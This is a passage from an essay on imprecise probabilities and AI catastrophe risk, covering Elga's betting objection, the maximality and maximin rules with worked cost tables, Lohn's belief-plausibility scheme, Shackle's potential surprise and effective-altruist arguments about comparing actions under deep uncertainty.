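She knows that she will be offered both bets and will learn nothing about H between the offers. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it irrational to refuse both. Someone with a precise credence in H would never refuse both, because Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60 percent and Bet B at any credence above 40 percent.

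Suppose her range for H runs from 10 to 80 percent. Bet A has a positive expected value under some probability functions in her set and a negative one under others, so it seems she may refuse it. The same is true of Bet B. If she refuses both, she has passed up $5.

Elga considers several rules that would stop a bettor from refusing both bets. The bettor could act as if her credence were the midpoint, 45 percent, but then she would be relying on a precise number, which her evidence was supposed not to justify. She could drop from her set every probability function that disagrees with a choice she has made, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could treat each refusal as permissible but the two together as irrational. Elga replies that once she has refused Bet A, her choice about Bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered Bet A. If she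 cares only about money, her earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

Chandler answers that at least one version of the imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker principle than Elga's, and that Elga gives no good reason for insisting on the stronger one. The objection is also weaker because a permissive rule does not force the analyst to refuse both bets. She can see that accepting both guarantees $5, and the rule permits her to accept each one. Elga would say that a theory of perfect rationality should forbid refusing both bets as well as allow accepting both. That is a fair demand on such a theory, but an analyst who plans ahead need not forgo the $5.

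The objection would have little effect on an estimate of AI risk even if it succeeded. Elga says that evidence may permit several precise credences. He would require the sceptic to replace the range of 0.5 to 6.2 percent with a single number, but that number could still be either 0.5 or 6.2.

### Choosing a precaution

A range can still guide a decision. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe lies between 0.001 and 0.2, a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would halve the risk. If the risk is p, the expected cost is 100p without the precaution and 1 + 50p with it.

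| Risk | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 11 |

The precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 2 percent, and the range includes values on both sides.

The rule called maximality permits an option unless another does better under every probability function in the set. Going without the precaution is better at a probability of 0.001 and taking it is better at 0.2, so both are permitted. Maximality would require the precaution if the range ran from 0.03 to 0.2, and would rule it out if the range ran from 0.001 to 0.015.

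Maximin compares the worst case for each option. The highest expected cost is 20 without the precaution and 11 with it, so maximin requires the precaution. The lower end of the risk range does not affect the result. If the range were 0 to 100 percent, the worst cases would cost 100 without the precaution and 50 plus its price with it, so maximin would require the precaution at any price below 50 units. An analyst who had learned nothing about a threat would therefore be willing to spend more on it than one who had narrowed the risk to between 0.1 and 20 percent.

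An agent who applies maximin to one bet at a time also refuses both of Elga's bets, because Bet A has an expected loss of $5 if the chance of rain is 80 percent, and Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 if the chance is 10 percent. An agent who applies maximin to the pair as a single plan accepts both, because together they guarantee a gain of $5.

Neither rule changes the estimate. A government that follows maximin acts as though the risk were 20 percent but has found no evidence that the risk is that high. People who argue for the precaution should say whether they are relying on the evidence or on a policy of guarding against the top of the range.

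### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers ask experts for more than a probability. The main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the degree of belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would estimate the probability at 1/3.

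Lohn records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is belief plus ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing belief by the sum of the two confidences.

Representing ignorance separately can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.25, while a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The skeptics might have a belief of 0.4995 that nothing will happen and the concerned group only 0.0015, with each group assigning the rest to ignorance. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. The study didn't include the questions needed to tell whether they do.

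The analyst's table fits this scheme. It assigns 0.06 to listed catastrophes, 0.64 to listed safe futures and 0.30 to R, so her belief in catastrophe is 6 percent and its plausibility is 36 percent. Lohn's formula then gives 0.06/0.70, or 8.6 percent, the same figure as the silent version of open-minded Bayesianism. This is a reasonable total only if unlisted futures are catastrophic as often as listed ones, so the formula implicitly assumes that P(C given R) is also 8.6 percent.

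The scheme also needs a rule for combining experts' numbers, such as 15 percent confidence in catastrophe from one expert and 20 percent from another. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers together and find how much of the total pairs one expert's confidence in catastrophe with the other's confidence in safety. Dempster's rule discards this conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

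| What the experts' remaining 85 and 80 percent mean | Belief to plausibility, Dempster | Belief to plausibility, Yager |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32–100% | 32–100% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2% | 3–32% |
| Confidence in safety, from experts who are each 30 percent reliable | 7.8–58% | 7.6–59% |

The same two opening figures can yield a belief of 32 percent or 3 percent. This strongly supports Lohn's advice to ask experts how good the evidence is on each side, but it is also a reason not to put much trust in the combined numbers. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but forecasters of AI risk tend to read the same reports. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging, which would give a belief of about 5 percent in the last row of the table. Lohn also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of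 evidence than at judging probabilities.

### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to give up probabilities altogether for decisions that change the situation in which they are made. When a firm launches a new product, for example, its rivals' responses create possibilities that didn't exist when it was deciding. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that risk analysts have neglected Shackle's alternative. Their field had faced his problem by 1981, when Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who worries only about the scenarios an analysis has left out. They answered by adding a catch-all category for those scenarios, but Shackle had already objected that nobody knows what probability to give such a category.

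His alternative is to ask how surprised one would be if a hypothesis came true. Zero means that one sees nothing to prevent it, and the maximum means that one considers it impossible. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a dozen incompatible futures can all have zero, and so can the residual hypothesis that covers everything else. When someone describes gradual disempowerment, the analyst gives it a degree of surprise and leaves the others unchanged. She can't have reserved too little for the residual hypothesis, because there was no total to divide.

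A hypothesis that could come true by several routes is only as surprising as the least surprising route. If the analyst would not be at all surprised by some unlisted AI catastrophe, then AI catastrophe has a potential surprise of zero, meaning that she can't rule it out, however surprising each listed route may be.

An event with a probability of one half and one with a probability of one in a thousand may both have a potential surprise of zero, so a zero on this scale doesn't establish whether the probability of AI catastrophe is above or below 1 percent. Shackle's point about decisions that create new possibilities doesn't show that R has no probability, because R already includes futures that later decisions will bring about. It does suggest that P(R) should be high when many people are making such decisions at once.

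### When nobody can compare the options

Some effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, draw a more radical conclusion from imprecise probabilities. They argue that anyone who cares equally about all beings, now and in the distant future, can't tell whether most efforts to improve the world will do more good than harm.

The model starts with the hypotheses a person has thought of and adds a catch-all for those she hasn't. Even the hypotheses she has thought of are coarse, since "a misaligned AI takes over" covers worlds that differ enormously in value. She therefore breaks each one down into more specific versions and assigns every version a value. Her credal set is a set of probability functions, each of which gives the probability of every version if she takes a given action. The action therefore has a set of expected values, one for each function. According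 to maximality, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every function.

Suppose action A is 2 units better than action B in the futures she has described, which have a probability of 0.7. In the remaining futures it might be anywhere from 10 units worse to 10 units better. The overall difference is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × d, with d between −10 and 10

which runs from −1.6 to 4.4, so she can't say which action is better. If somebody improved A by 1 unit in every future, the difference would run from −0.6 to 5.4 and she still couldn't say. This isn't indifference, because the smallest improvement would settle a choice between two options of exactly equal value.

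The argument depends on d having a wide range. Its proponents point out that people come across new considerations through their interests, their friends and whatever they happen to read, so the considerations they know of are a sample biased in an unknown direction. Later discoveries have also reversed earlier judgments. Early warnings about AI, for example, seemed clearly beneficial but may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help much, because each category a person can reason about still contains good and bad versions that she can't weigh against each other. These problems don't arise for familiar choices, such as which sandwich to eat, because the person understands what she is choosing and has made similar choices many times without disaster.

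One reply is that a person can still compare the probability functions in her set. If those that favor A seem more plausible to her overall than those that favor B, she can choose A and explain why. Proponents of imprecise probability answer that this brings back the precise weights she had given up, based on intuitions that nobody has tested against outcomes so large and remote. The original reply still has some force, though, if no fact settles which prior is correct. There would then be no fact for her intuition to get wrong, and she would be choosing a starting point, as everyone must.

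Another reply appeals to what makes learning possible. Suppose someone has drawn 99 balls from a box of 100, and all were red. If her prior makes every arrangement of red and blue balls equally likely, the last ball has a 50 percent chance of being red. If her prior favors simple rules, the chance is more than 99 percent. Someone who could find no other reason to prefer either prior might act on the second, because under the first she could never learn anything. This is a practical reason for choosing a prior, and people who think that credences should depend only on evidence will not accept it as a reason for belief.

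A bolder version of the practical reply assumes that the choice between two actions rarely makes a vast difference to the total good in the world. Arguments that combine a tiny chance of an enormous effect with doubt about whether the effect is good or bad should then have little influence. In the example, if d is limited to between −1 and 1, the overall difference is between 1.1 and 1.7, so A is better. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, which comes very close to contradicting the original argument. The assumption could also count against efforts to prevent AI catastrophe, unless someone has solid evidence that a particular effort reduces the risk.

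Critics add that if any single number is arbitrary, so are the ends of a range. Proponents concede this but say that a rough range goes less far beyond the evidence than a single number does. That seems right, though the ends matter a great deal when a small change in them determines whether two actions are comparable.

The credence in catastrophe doesn't settle which action is better. An analyst might be sure that the risk is between 5 and 20 percent and have no idea whether a proposed law would raise or lower it. Even if her range ran from 0.001 to 0.2, she might know that a free precaution which halves the risk is worth taking, because it helps at every value. Suppose instead that the precaution carries a loss of 1 unit and a catastrophe a loss of 100. If the precaution halves the risk, its worst expected loss is 11 units, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so maximin favors it. If it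 may backfire, multiplying the risk by anything from 0.5 to 1.2, its worst expected loss rises to 25 units and maximin rejects it, although the risk without the precaution is still between 0.001 and 0.2.

If people know so little about unlisted futures that they can't say how valuable those futures would be, they probably can't say how often they would be catastrophic either, so P(C given R) should have a wide range. However, this uncertainty can change the total risk by at most P(R). Value has no such limit, so a few unlisted futures that are good or bad enough can reverse a comparison between actions even if their combined probability is tiny.
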